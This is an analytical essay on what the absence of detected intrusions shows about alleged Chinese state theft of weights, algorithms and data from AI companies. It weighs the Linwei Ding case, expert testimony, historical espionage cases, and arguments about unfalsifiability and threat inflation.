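# When no breach is found: what undetected intrusions can and cannot show about state theft from AI companies

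## The claims about theft from AI companies and the public record

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other companies that build the most capable AI systems hold files and know-how that rivals and foreign governments want. American officials, investors and researchers have warned for several years that China is stealing this material. A few thefts have come to light, but much of the argument is about whether failing to find evidence of a theft counts against the claim that one took place.

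In early March 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued online with a fellow investor, Vinod Khosla, about OpenAI's growing secrecy. He called American AI labs the "security equivalent of Swiss cheese", as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay calling for far tighter security at AI companies, quotes a longer passage in which Andreessen says his "own assumption" is that every one of these labs is "fully penetrated" and that China already copies their research and code each night.

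The second statement came from inside a lab and reached print third-hand. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies, had been interviewing insiders about security at the leading AI companies. Its technology chief, Edouard Harris, told The Washington Times (2024) that one insider had passed on a conversation between an AI worker and a lab's security official. The official reportedly said the lab had no concern about Chinese theft because no model resembling its work had appeared in China. Harris did not name the lab, and he told the story as an example of bad reasoning. His own view was close to Andreessen's. He told the paper that American AI work "is just being stolen on a routine basis".

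Andreessen assumed that China had everything, by which he meant research and code. An unnamed official, who was looking for finished models, inferred that it had nothing. Neither cited a discovered theft. A thief could hold research and code for a long time without producing a finished model.

Here, "silence" means that a search or ordinary monitoring has found no intrusion. An intrusion is any unauthorised access to an organisation's systems, whether or not the intruder takes anything. The claim that silence does not refute theft is modest and often correct. It is a much bigger claim that silence confirms a skilled thief, because that treats missing evidence as support. In his passage, Andreessen argues from how easy he thinks the break-in would be. He never mentions the lack of a discovered breach, so he does not make the bigger claim.

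### What there is to take

Helen Toner is interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. Her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) divides an AI company's trade secrets into the trained model and the three inputs used to make it: algorithms, data and hardware. The distinction matters here because theft of each would leave different traces.

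A trained model is a file of numbers, called the model weights, and whoever holds the file can run the model. A thief who gets it doesn't need the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training. Toner put the file size for today's leading models at several terabytes. Moving that much data out of a network is possible but not trivial, and a company that monitors its outgoing traffic may notice the transfer. But the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place, so the company won't find its weights missing.

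Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for designing and training models. They can be as short as a single sentence, which an intruder could read in an internal chat and copy onto paper. Researchers also remember them when they change employers, and the only trace may then be a legal job offer. Situational Awareness argued in 2024 that these secrets mattered more than model weights at that stage, because stealing GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would not help China much without the methods used to build it. If that is right, the most valuable kind of theft in 2024 was also the least likely to be detected.

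Training data is bulky. It includes text collections of several trillion words, examples that people have written by hand, and large sets of human ratings of AI answers. Outside suppliers hold some of it, so the evidence of a theft may be in a supplier's logs rather than the AI company's. A rival can also recreate part of the data by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation requires only customer accounts, not an intrusion, and it leaves traces in those accounts.

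Chip designs are ordinary documents that are easy to copy and hide, but a thief needs a leading-edge factory to use them. As Toner pointed out, the Taiwanese company TSMC operates the great majority of those factories. Someone outside the thief's circle would have to handle the design before it became a chip.

The motive to steal has also changed, so it is risky to apply a judgement from 2024 to 2026. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission in April that China had limited reasons to steal American AI until recently, but that this was changing for several reasons. The best models had begun to give a practical advantage in hacking, and Anthropic was withholding one of them, Mythos, from the public, so outsiders could not try it. The AI companies also knew of thousands of newly found, unfixed software flaws, which would be useful to a spy service.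 Lohn also described China's incentives as mixed, because its government blocks American AI services and has discouraged purchases of American chips.

### How intrusions come to light

A company can learn of an intrusion from its own monitoring, from an outside warning, or from the stolen material turning up somewhere.

Monitoring software records what happens on the company's machines and flags unusual events, such as a large upload or a login from an unexpected country. According to The Wire China, which covered the trial of a former Google engineer, one of Google's logging systems captures about three trillion data points on employees' activity every day. Software that tracks uploads and downloads records another six million events. Because of this volume, investigators read what the software flags and go back to the rest only when they have a reason to.

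The reason to look for a breach often has to come from outside the company, from the police, a supplier, a customer or a stranger with a tip. It can also come from what thieves do with the stolen goods. Criminals who sell data have to show it to buyers, and criminals who steal computing power run up a bill that the victim eventually notices. Google's incident responders have described thieves who hijack a company's paid access to AI models and make fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. A spy service that copies a document and reads it in private produces neither sign. The security official in the Gladstone story was relying only on stolen goods coming to light, and only in the form of a look-alike model.

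The engineer in that trial was Linwei Ding, and his case is the best-documented theft from an AI company. It also shows the routes working and failing in turn. Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the chips and networks in its AI data centres. From May 2022 he copied text and screenshots from internal pages into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. This stripped out the author names and folder labels that Google's software used to flag confidential material. Meanwhile he was building a company in China, and in November 2023 he pitched it to investors on stage in Beijing.

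According to The Wire China, Google's security team noticed in early December 2023 that Ding had uploaded 66 files. An investigator called him by video on 8 December. Ding was in China, where it was one in the morning, and the investigator noted that the room was dark and Ding looked dishevelled. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case. By then Ding had uploaded more than 14,000 pages. An intern was swiping Ding's badge at the office to make him look present, and Google failed to notice that his laptop was connecting from China.

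He resigned on 26 December. Three days later, according to Tucker (2024), in *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*, Google officials learned of the Beijing pitch. The tip came from outside the company, and its source is still not public. Investigators searched the laptop's past logs only after that, and found the hundreds of uploads, the first made nineteen months earlier.

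Situational Awareness takes the case as proof of how easy it is to evade security even at Google, and says Ding "only got caught" because he did other stupid things, such as starting prominent companies in China. That is slightly too strong, since the 66 files had drawn attention before the tip arrived, but his activities in China did expose the theft. Google had already investigated Ding specifically and come away believing there was little to find, even though the evidence was in its own records.

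Two further details of the Ding case show why a search that finds nothing does not rule out theft. Ding was an employee, not an intruder in the strict sense. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported his lawyers' argument that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied. A search for hackers in Google's network could have correctly found none while the theft went on. His sales pitch surfaced in Beijing, but Google's technology did not. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the files to anyone, so a search for a copied Google system in China might well have found nothing either.

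### The known incidents up to December 2026

Four cases make up the core of the public record.

- 2023, OpenAI. An attacker got into the company's internal communication channels and extracted information about how it develops its technology, which makes this a theft of algorithmic secrets. Toner, who lists the case, does not identify the attacker or describe how OpenAI found out. The public learned of it in July 2024, from *The New York Times*.
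- January 2026, Google. A jury convicted Ding over the thefts of 2022 and 2023. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes what he took: more than two thousand pages of trade secrets on Google's AI chips, on the network cards that link them, and on the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The thief was an employee, and an outside tip exposed the full extent of the theft.
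- Spring 2026, Mercor. Hackers seized four terabytes of data from this supplier of training datasets to the leading American AI companies. Much of it could probably serve to train advanced models, in Toner's assessment. Her testimony names no culprit and does not explain how the breach came to light.
- October 2026, Fireworks. This company runs AI models for other businesses, and it suffered two breaches in one month, as Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October. Outside investigators blamed a well-known criminal group out for money, which had taken billing information and access credentials. In the second, attackers came in through a cloud provider, reached development machines on 24 October and gained access to internal data and customers' datasets. Greig attributes that one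 to cybercriminals as well, without naming a group. His report does not say what first alerted Fireworks in either case, though at least one customer, the software company Notion, learned of the trouble because Fireworks told it.

Ding's economic espionage convictions have been overturned, though people still cite his case as proof of Chinese state espionage. The jury had found him guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official said after the verdict that Ding had stolen "on behalf of China's government", and also called the case the first conviction ever on AI-related economic espionage charges. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August 2026 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of evidence of this, but let the theft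 counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's ruling, which described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". People on both sides of the argument about what the absence of detected breaches shows can cite that description. A feeble theft went undiscovered at Google for nineteen months, which suggests that a competent one might have gone undiscovered for longer. But the most thoroughly investigated case of AI theft on record was not proven in court to be a state operation.

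On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to only a year minus a day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The US State Department has nonetheless sanctioned Ding's business network, and he is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

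None of the four entries establishes a theft by a state. Two have no publicly identified culprit in the accounts above, one involved an employee whose espionage counts failed, and criminals carried out the other.

None of these cases involves the weights of a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced systems of its day. Toner's list of thefts from top firms, dated 22 April 2026, contains no theft of weights by a state or by anyone else. In his testimony of 30 April, Lohn named weights among the things China may want to steal, but the acquisitions he described were through recruitment, smuggled chips and distillation, and he reported no state theft of weights. Both witnesses were giving examples, not a complete list, and their testimony cannot cover the seven months since. This evidence therefore supports only the claim that two expert accounts from April 2026 contain no confirmed case.

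The public record also underrepresents quiet thefts, because a theft enters it only after somebody has found it and made it public. People disagree about by how much, and they fall roughly into three camps. The first holds that a lack of evidence is consistent with a skilled thief, or even points to one, because a capable intelligence service would leave little to find. The second replies that a claim that survives every failed search cannot be tested, so listeners should discount it. The third holds that a lack of evidence counts against a theft in proportion to how good the search was, so it counts heavily if the search would very probably have found the thief and hardly at all if nobody looked.

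## The case that silence is what skilled theft looks like

The argument that a search would find nothing even while China was stealing from American AI companies has four steps.

1. China has strong reasons to steal from these companies, and the spies and hackers to do it.
2. The companies' defences are too weak to keep out a capable state.
3. Skilled intruders hide their tracks, and they don't have to show anyone what they took.
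4. So if the theft is going on, people should expect to find no trace of it.

The last step describes only what the world would look like if China were stealing, and leaves open whether it is. Several well-known statements that the theft is already happening therefore need other grounds as well.

### Motive, weak defences and concealment

The motive is the easiest part of this case to accept, because stolen research lets a rival catch up without paying for the work or waiting for it. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that China's Ministry of State Security would today be "looking at frontier model companies", according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

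China also has a record of espionage. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, wrote in his *Statement for the Record* (2026) of an "unprecedented campaign of industrial espionage". *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024), a talk by a former member of Anthropic's security team, gives two examples. Chinese hackers stole plans for the F-35 fighter by going through less secure companies in its supply chain. Chinese hackers also stole 22 million personnel records from the US government, including material from security clearance forms. The owners had strong reasons to guard both the plans and the records. However, Ladish could cite these thefts because they became public.

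The research organisation RAND warned in 2024 that protecting model weights would take far more investment than companies seemed likely to make. Its report set out five levels of security. Level 3 should stop well-organised criminals, and level 5 is designed for a determined attack by a top state. Ladish's "informed guess" in February 2024 was that most AI companies were between levels 2 and 3.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), by the brothers who run Gladstone AI, describes two flaws that a former OpenAI researcher told them about. One could give access to the weights of the company's most valuable model. The other would have let any employee copy weights off the servers undetected. The researcher said that staff had reported both flaws and that the company left them unaddressed for months. *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*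 (Perrigo) quotes OpenAI's reply that the claims "appear outdated". If the researcher was right about the second flaw, a theft that used it would have left no evidence for the company to find.

The evidence that state hacking in general goes undetected is weaker than it first looks. Ladish says leaked records from the National Security Agency, America's electronic spying service, prove that most attacks by states are never detected, because most of the targets on the agency's lists never appear in public reports of hacking. But the agency may not have hacked every target, and a victim can find an intrusion and keep quiet about it. The comparison shows that the public seldom hears of state hacking, but measured detection rates are needed to show whether victims seldom notice it.

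One lab security official saw no look-alike Chinese model and concluded that there had been no theft. The Harris brothers were perplexed that anyone expected spies to flaunt what they had taken. Jeremie Harris told The Washington Times that labs were looking at public leaderboards, which rank AI models by test scores, and reasoning that without a Chinese result of their quality "they must not have stolen". A spy service could run a stolen model privately, or pass on a training method that leaves no obvious mark on the models made with it. The official's inference therefore fails, but that is no reason to think a theft took place, and the brothers base that claim on other grounds.

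### What the main statements rest on

Andreessen's March 2024 statement relies only on weak security and cites no incident or source. He wrote that Chinese penetration of the labs would be "trivially easy", for instance by bribing cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops, then said he assumed every lab was already "fully penetrated".

In the same quarrel, Andreessen wrote that OpenAI "must be immediately nationalized", then clarified that he didn't want the government to step in. Hetzner reported that he was mainly attacking OpenAI's turn towards secrecy. Assuming that China had everything suited that argument, because there is little point in hiding research from the public if the main rival already has it. Elon Musk joined in to say that it "would certainly be easy for a state actor to steal their IP". Andreessen's reasons support that claim much better than his own claim that China had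 already taken everything.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published Situational Awareness in June 2024. His chapter on lab security is mostly a forecast. He wrote that "we will leak key AGI breakthroughs" to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. He meant the methods for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most of what people can. That period ended in June 2026, and no public evidence settles whether he was right.

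But some of the chapter is about the present. Aschenbrenner says that the labs are "leaking 3x algorithmic secrets all over the place", meaning methods worth a threefold increase in computing power. He cites poor vetting, gossip at San Francisco parties, screens visible through office windows and a long list of past feats by state hackers. He also calls the Google engineer Linwei Ding's theft "probably just the tip of the iceberg". One discovered thief is some evidence that there are others, but nobody can tell how many without knowing how often such thieves get caught, and nobody knows that.

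One passage in the chapter weakens the case for total penetration. Aschenbrenner thought China's leaders had probably not yet grasped how much AI would matter, and so were not yet making their most extreme efforts. He called this the "saving grace".

The strongest statement came from the Harris brothers in April 2025: "All of our frontier labs are almost certainly CCP-penetrated." They add in a note that other powers have likely penetrated them too. They cite a former defence official with long experience of counterintelligence, who told them that the labs were almost certainly "severely penetrated", but they don't say what he had seen.

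The Harris brothers then add their own view that "we should assume" the Chinese government knows every algorithmic secret the American labs have, because the secrets "clearly aren't hard for them to steal". They also think Beijing has passed the secrets to Chinese AI companies, but say they have no specific information about which ones. This is a planning assumption, like their argument that American strategy should not depend on China having failed to infiltrate TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. Such assumptions are sensible for someone designing defences, because wrongly assuming safety could be disastrous. But a planner can assume the worst while thinking it only 30% likely. The Harris brothers move freely between "we should assume" and "almost certainly", though these are different claims.

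Unlike Andreessen and Aschenbrenner, the brothers also have testimony. In interviews between 2022 and early 2024, lab insiders told them that leading model weights were "being regularly stolen by nation-state actors". If true, this would establish that states had stolen from those labs. But the brothers don't name a lab, date or culprit, or explain how the insiders knew.

Other insiders seem to have been inferring theft from bad security. One researcher described a running joke that the lab was China's best, since spies were probably seeing all of its work. A former OpenAI researcher said the company's leaders knew that China had "probably penetrated them", but stressed that he was only guessing at what they thought. Two further accounts sound more like reports of real events. A former senior intelligence official spoke of non-public cases in which China had acquired unpublished Google research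 and made it available to university students. Perrigo writes that the brothers learned of an attack on a top American company's AI data centre in which the attacker, whom he doesn't identify, stole intellectual property.

By 2026 some of the warnings had become more careful. *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, testimony to the House Intelligence Committee by David Feith, a fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank, begins with an imagined crisis over Taiwan in which China uses "a frontier model stolen from a compromised American AI lab". Feith says that "pieces" of each of his scenarios have already happened. For the labs, he cites Ding's theft and the distillation of American models through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Neither involved stolen weights, and in August the judge overturned the part of the Ding verdict that Feith mentions, the economic espionage conviction.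 Feith calls the labs "prime targets" and points out that their employees travel, change jobs and publish, but he doesn't claim that China has infiltrated them.

Critics may fairly attack the claim that finding no breach confirms a skilled thief, but none of these people makes it. Andreessen and Feith don't mention the lack of discovered breaches. Aschenbrenner lists hidden attacks to show what states can do, and the Harris brothers say only that the lack of discovered breaches doesn't clear China. Ladish said of the theft of weights and other crucial material, "I expect it has already happened", but he reasons from weak security and the skill of state hackers.

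These statements are less independent than their number suggests, because much of what they say is the same judgement about weak security, repeated from one source to the next. Aschenbrenner quotes Andreessen at length, and the Harris brothers cite Aschenbrenner. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025), an article in the defence journal War on the Rocks, reuses the "swiss cheese" phrase and relies on the Harris report to say that Chinese intelligence capabilities "probably already provide access" to model weights. It opens with the more cautious claim that Chinese services are "very likely targeting" the labs.

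### Spying that stayed hidden for years

The best support for this view comes from history. Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, before America had a nuclear monopoly. This helps Feith's side more than his own account does, which says that the monopoly lasted only as long as it took Soviet spies to penetrate the project.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union from 1941 to 1949. He spent about two of those years at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. In June 1945 he handed over a description of the plutonium bomb, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy. During those four years, anyone who took the lack of a Soviet bomb as proof that nothing had been stolen would have made the same mistake as the lab official.

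A Soviet error, not security at Los Alamos, exposed Klaus Fuchs. Moscow enciphered its telegrams with one-time pads, sheets of random numbers that make a cipher unbreakable if each sheet is used only once, but its suppliers had printed some sheets twice. American codebreakers started on the stored telegrams in 1943, in the project later called Venona. In December 1946 they read one that listed scientists working on the bomb, and by September 1949 the decrypts pointed to Fuchs. He confessed the following January. The decrypts also exposed Theodore Hall, another Los Alamos physicist. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him, and the public learned about him only after the government released the decrypts in 1995. Historians identified another Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, in 2019.

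Investigators had earlier grounds to suspect Fuchs. British security had a report from the 1930s that he was a communist, but cleared him. In September 1945 a Soviet cipher clerk defected in Canada with papers that exposed a different physicist on the British side of the project. During the investigation that followed, Canadian police found Fuchs's name in a suspect's address book.

The Crypto AG operation lasted far longer. This Swiss company sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought it in 1970 and had it rig machines so they could read customers' messages. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, and the CIA continued until 2018. The full story came out in February 2020, when *The Washington Post* and two European broadcasters reported on an internal CIA history they had obtained. This wasn't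 strictly an intrusion, since the customers bought and installed the machines themselves. The nearest counterpart at an AI company would be sabotaged data-centre equipment, which the Harris brothers also worry about.

There were signs in this case too. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying, and *The Baltimore Sun* described the rigged machines in 1995. Many governments kept buying them anyway. The Soviet Union and China never bought them, because they distrusted the company's ties to the West. They were right, though they hadn't found a breach. They had reasoned from who stood to gain and who was close to whom, much as Andreessen and Aschenbrenner do.

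So it would not be surprising if Chinese spying on AI companies were real and still unexposed in December 2026, less than three years after Andreessen's post. Fuchs went unexposed for eight years and Crypto AG for nearly fifty. But these cases are weaker evidence that the spying is happening. In both, clues pointed to a specific person or company long before the exposure, so the silence was never complete. Both are also famous because the suspicion turned out to be correct. Historians rarely write about suspicions that came to nothing, so famous cases don't show how often a suspicion without a discovered breach proves right.

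### From "could be" to "almost certainly"

Motive, weak defences and skill at hiding show that theft could be happening undetected. The claim that labs are "almost certainly" penetrated needs more support, starting with a definition of "penetrated". The word arguably covers one employee at each lab having at some point passed something to Chinese intelligence. It also covers a hacker with lasting access to internal messages, or a complete copy of the weights in Beijing. The first is much more plausible than the last. The Harris brothers report that a large share of lab researchers are Chinese nationals, and that China's security ministry pressures people through their relatives at home. This gives China opportunities to recruit informants, but it is not evidence against any particular researcher, and it is very weak evidence that anyone has copied several terabytes of weights.

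The argument also depends on China having made a serious effort. There is good evidence of some effort, since the Harris brothers cite phishing emails that a Chinese hacking group sent to OpenAI staff. It is less clear how hard China was trying in 2024 and early 2025. Aschenbrenner thought that the extreme measures were still to come, and Lohn told Congress in April 2026 that China had had limited reasons to steal American AI until recently. China's motive has grown since then, so "almost certainly" may be easier to defend now than when the Harris brothers wrote it.

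The argument also requires that the effort worked. It is strong here, because a spy service can fail many times and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt had a 10% chance and the attempts were independent, twenty of them would give an 88% chance of at least one success. Nobody has published a figure for the number of attempts or the success rate, so this calculation shows only how "almost certainly" could be true. Aschenbrenner also gives an example of secrets that stayed safe despite being easy to steal. Some trading firms have kept their edge even though an employee could give away their secrets in an hour's conversation.

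It is also harder to show that China has penetrated all the leading labs than that it has penetrated any one of them. Suppose there are five leading labs and a 95% chance that China has penetrated each one. If the five cases were independent, the chance that it had penetrated all of them would be only 77%. They probably aren't independent, since the same service would be attacking similar defences, so the true figure would probably be higher. Still, confidence about every lab requires near certainty about each, and the public accounts, most of which don't name a lab, are far too thin for that.

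Finally, the theft has to have stayed hidden, and two of the grounds explain this differently. The general argument is that a skilled thief keeps the victim from noticing. But if insiders really knew that states were regularly stealing weights, somebody had noticed, and the public has heard nothing because the companies or the government kept quiet. Both explanations could hold for different thefts. However, an insider who had only inferred the theft from poor security would add nothing to the argument from weak defences, and the Harris brothers' one-sentence account doesn't show whether their insiders knew of thefts or inferred them.

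The "almost certainly" therefore rests mostly on the former defence official's judgement. He may well have seen classified evidence that would justify it. Without knowing whether he has, a reader has good grounds to think that China has tried to get into the leading labs, and fair grounds to think that it has obtained some algorithmic secrets from at least one. There is much weaker public evidence that China copies everything from every lab each night or regularly steals weights.

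## The case that such claims cannot be tested and inflate the threat

Suppose an AI company hires outside investigators who spend three months examining its logs and machines and find nothing. Someone who thinks the company is "almost certainly" penetrated can reply that the intruder wiped the logs, hid where nobody looked, or was an employee. Each reply is reasonable. Google's own investigator, for example, closed the case on Linwei Ding while the evidence was in Google's records. But if the person making the claim has a reply like this for every possible search, no search could count against the claim, and a listener learns very little about the company from it.

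Sceptics add that many people benefit from making the danger sound greater or more certain than the evidence supports, which scholars call threat inflation.

### A password that nobody has guessed yet

The most careful version of the argument comes from Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016). He starts from the point that seeing someone break into a system shows it is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because a break-in may still come later.

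One example is the rule that a safe password needs at least eight characters, including capitals and symbols. To refute it, someone would need a password that breaks the rule but is still safe. Herley offers a six-character lowercase password that he had used at a major online retailer for fifteen years without trouble. But a defender of the rule can say that no attacker has tried it yet, and can say the same after thirty years. Only a break-in would settle the argument, and it would support the rule.

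Herley explains this using sets. Let Y be the set of passwords that will keep the account safe. A break-in shows that a password is outside Y, but no observation can show that a password is in Y. To call a feature X necessary for safety is to say that every password in Y has X. Disproving this would require identifying a password in Y that lacks X, which nobody can do. The claim is therefore unfalsifiable for any X, even the requirement that a password contain the name of a bird.

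Claims that a defence is *enough*, by contrast, can be disproved. A single guessed twelve-character password disproves the claim that twelve characters will keep an account safe. Herley warns that people easily go from claiming a defence is enough to claiming it is necessary, because the same observations seem to support both.

Security demands therefore pile up, because each newly discovered attack justifies adding a defence but no observation ever justifies dropping one. Herley gives the example of a person with a hundred accounts who follows the advice to use a different random password for each. Even if the passwords are only modestly strong, that means memorising the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi. In a 2017 IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, he said that experts had got a lot wrong about passwords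 and had needed decades to find out.

### From "insecure" to "already breached"

The claim "you have been breached" is similar, in that finding an intruder proves it but failing to find one doesn't refute it. A general rule such as "every lab below RAND's level 5 has been penetrated" is also hard to refute, because that would take a lab below level 5 that had certainly never been penetrated, and nobody can certify one. Aschenbrenner took Linwei Ding's theft as a sign of much more undiscovered theft. If a discovered theft raises the estimate of what China has taken, and a clean audit never lowers it, then here too the estimate can only go up.

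However, the analogy is imperfect because Herley's proof depends on an open-ended future, whereas whether somebody copied a certain file last March is already settled. A company has a finite number of machines, and a thorough enough search could in principle come close to establishing what happened on them. Missing logs and limited time are practical obstacles that differ from one company to the next. Herley's proof therefore doesn't show that claims of past theft are untestable, though it describes well what happens when believers treat every search as worthless.

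The analogy also fails in a way that weakens the other side's case. Herley assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs, and says that otherwise every statement about outcomes is unfalsifiable. The owner of a robbed bank account can see that the money is gone, but a company may never find out that a spy has read its training method. In that case even "our security is good enough", which Herley counts as a testable claim, becomes very hard to refute. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends revising security claims whenever a counterexample appears, much as Karl Popper recommended for scientific theories. This is good advice, but it works only if somebody notices the counterexamples. Anyone who uses Herley's argument against Andreessen must therefore also use it against the lab official who took comfort from the lack of a look-alike Chinese model.

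Herley points out that a prediction with no time limit can come true but can never be proved wrong. Aschenbrenner set a time limit on his forecast of leaks to China, but outsiders still can't tell whether it was right, because they might not see such a leak.

### Who gains from a formidable intruder

People who explain why a search found no breach usually credit the thief with great skill, and they tend to use words like "sophisticated" loosely. Ben Buchanan's *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations*, published by the Belfer Center, compares two sets of hackers from 2015. The security company Kaspersky had exposed one group, which it named Equation and called one of the most sophisticated in the world. Equation, quite likely part of America's National Security Agency, could hide code in a hard drive's built-in software, where it would survive even if the owner wiped the drive. That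 year the British phone company TalkTalk also called a breach of its own systems "sophisticated". Police looking into TalkTalk's breaches arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old. At least one of the break-ins reportedly relied on typing database commands into a website, an old trick that basic precautions would have blocked.

Buchanan explains that both hacked companies and security firms benefit from calling an attack sophisticated. A company that has lost its customers' data would rather blame a brilliant attacker than admit to skipping basic precautions. Its insurance claim also looks better if the breach was beyond its control. Security firms get press coverage when they publish reports on frightening hackers, and some in the trade call the genre "Advanced Persistent Marketing". Buchanan also complains that people too often call an operation sophisticated simply because it worked.

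Buchanan proposes judging intruders' skill by the tools they build, how fast they move, how well they hide and how many mistakes they make. Without a discovered intrusion there are no tools or mistakes to examine, so anyone who attributes an empty search to the thief's skill needs evidence from other operations. Buchanan provides some when he describes Project Sauron, a spying toolkit that its operators ran for at least five years before anyone exposed it. But he also argues that capable services save their best methods for the hardest targets. Researchers believe Equation used its hard-drive technique only five times. A sensible service uses the simplest tool that will do the job, and simple tools are often easier to catch. If the labs' defences are as poor as Andreessen and the Harris brothers say, spies would have little reason to use their best tools there. The labs might still miss the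 spies, but the reason would be weak defences rather than the spies' skill.

The motives Buchanan describes fit AI companies badly in one respect. The victims he discusses had already suffered an embarrassing breach and needed an excuse, whereas a lab with no known breach has a motive to say that all is well.

Lee and Rid (2014) argued in *OMG Cyber! Thirteen Reasons Why Hype Makes for Bad Policy* that many groups besides victims and security firms benefit from exaggerating the threat. Robert M. Lee was then a cyber-warfare officer in the US Air Force, and Thomas Rid was a professor at King's College London. They wrote that contractors use fear of cyber attack to win funding, the armed services use it to protect their budgets, members of Congress use it to reach voters, and journalists and academics get attention from it. Teams inside agencies also have an incentive to report more intrusions.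 A team that reports twice as many Chinese intrusions as last year looks productive, even if the increase came from analysts checking less carefully.

One of their examples resembles the AI debate because it also concerns a confident official claim without public evidence. In spring 2014 NATO's top commander, General Philip Breedlove, said that cyber attacks had been part of a "total decapitation" of Ukraine's command over Crimea. Lee and Rid found no public evidence that the attacks had played a significant part, and Breedlove offered none. They observed that journalists would expect at least some proof if an official blamed rebels for shooting down an airliner. They also noted that digital evidence tends to disappear over time, whereas historians usually learn more about a war as archives open and witnesses write memoirs. Companies delete logs and replace computers after a hack, so an old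 accusation becomes harder to confirm or refute.

Neither Lee and Rid nor Herley denies that the spying is real. "Cyber-espionage does take place, and on a major scale," Lee and Rid wrote. Herley said much the same in his interview, but he rejected the claim by the head of the National Security Agency that it was "the greatest transfer of wealth in history". The figures behind that claim came from other people, and Herley recognised that one of them was based on survey methods he and a colleague had already criticised in detail. In *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data*, Valeriano and Maness (2018) argue more broadly that their own field makes sweeping claims based on few observations.

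Resting the sceptics' case mainly on motives would be a mistake, because people on both sides have something to gain, and a person who gains from a claim may still be right. Security advisers find work when companies fear China, and AI companies keep customers and investors when they don't seem to have lost anything. These motives are a reason to ask for evidence, but they don't show what that evidence would be.

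### Jeffrey Ding's charge of dogma

A recent dispute about AI policy depends on the same kind of confidence. Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two futures. In one, the United States tightens its controls on chip exports, curbs distillation and leads China by 12 to 24 months. In the other, it does neither, Chinese models stay only a few months behind, and authoritarian governments help to set the rules for AI. Anthropic says Chinese labs have world-class talent, but that they have kept up despite a chip shortage by smuggling chips, using data centres abroad and distilling American models. It cites a federal prosecution over $2.5 billion of diverted servers, press reports about named Chinese companies, and people in China who describe distillation as a shortcut. It also admits that estimates of the American lead are "necessarily uncertain".

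Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who shares a surname with the convicted engineer, replied about two weeks later in his newsletter, ChinAI. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's policy writing to religious dogma, meaning confident opinions held regardless of contrary evidence, and lists seven assumptions. The one closest to Herley's argument is about when transformative AI will arrive, since a deadline that moves each time it comes near is no better than no deadline. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in January 2025 that it would come in 2026 or 2027, and now the company was writing about 2028. Jeffrey Ding says such AI has been two years away for as long as he has worked in the field.

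He also cites his own research on electricity against Anthropic's claim that an army could field a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". That research found that electricity changed armies over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics.

The critic's complaint about dates is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic wrote that it expects transformative AI to *have arrived* by 2028, which is compatible with an arrival in 2026 or 2027. One of his readers objected that he had barely considered AI speeding up its own development, and that possibility is the main reason to doubt that electricity is a good guide. On distillation, he mostly asks whether a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating books is the right one to complain, which doesn't address the evidence.

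Sceptics should welcome the evidence of distillation because it comes from detected activity. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of "industrial-scale campaigns" against its Claude model (CyberScoop, 2026). Toner told the Senate that the evidence of Chinese distillation was strong, though she thought distillation was far from the only factor. Anthropic's accusation is specific enough for the named companies to answer, unlike a claim such as "They have everything".

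Jeffrey Ding doesn't discuss undetected theft, so he can't be cited against Andreessen or the Harris brothers. But the advice he gives his students would apply to them too. He tells students to consider how an opponent would answer their question, and then to concede some ground or argue back.

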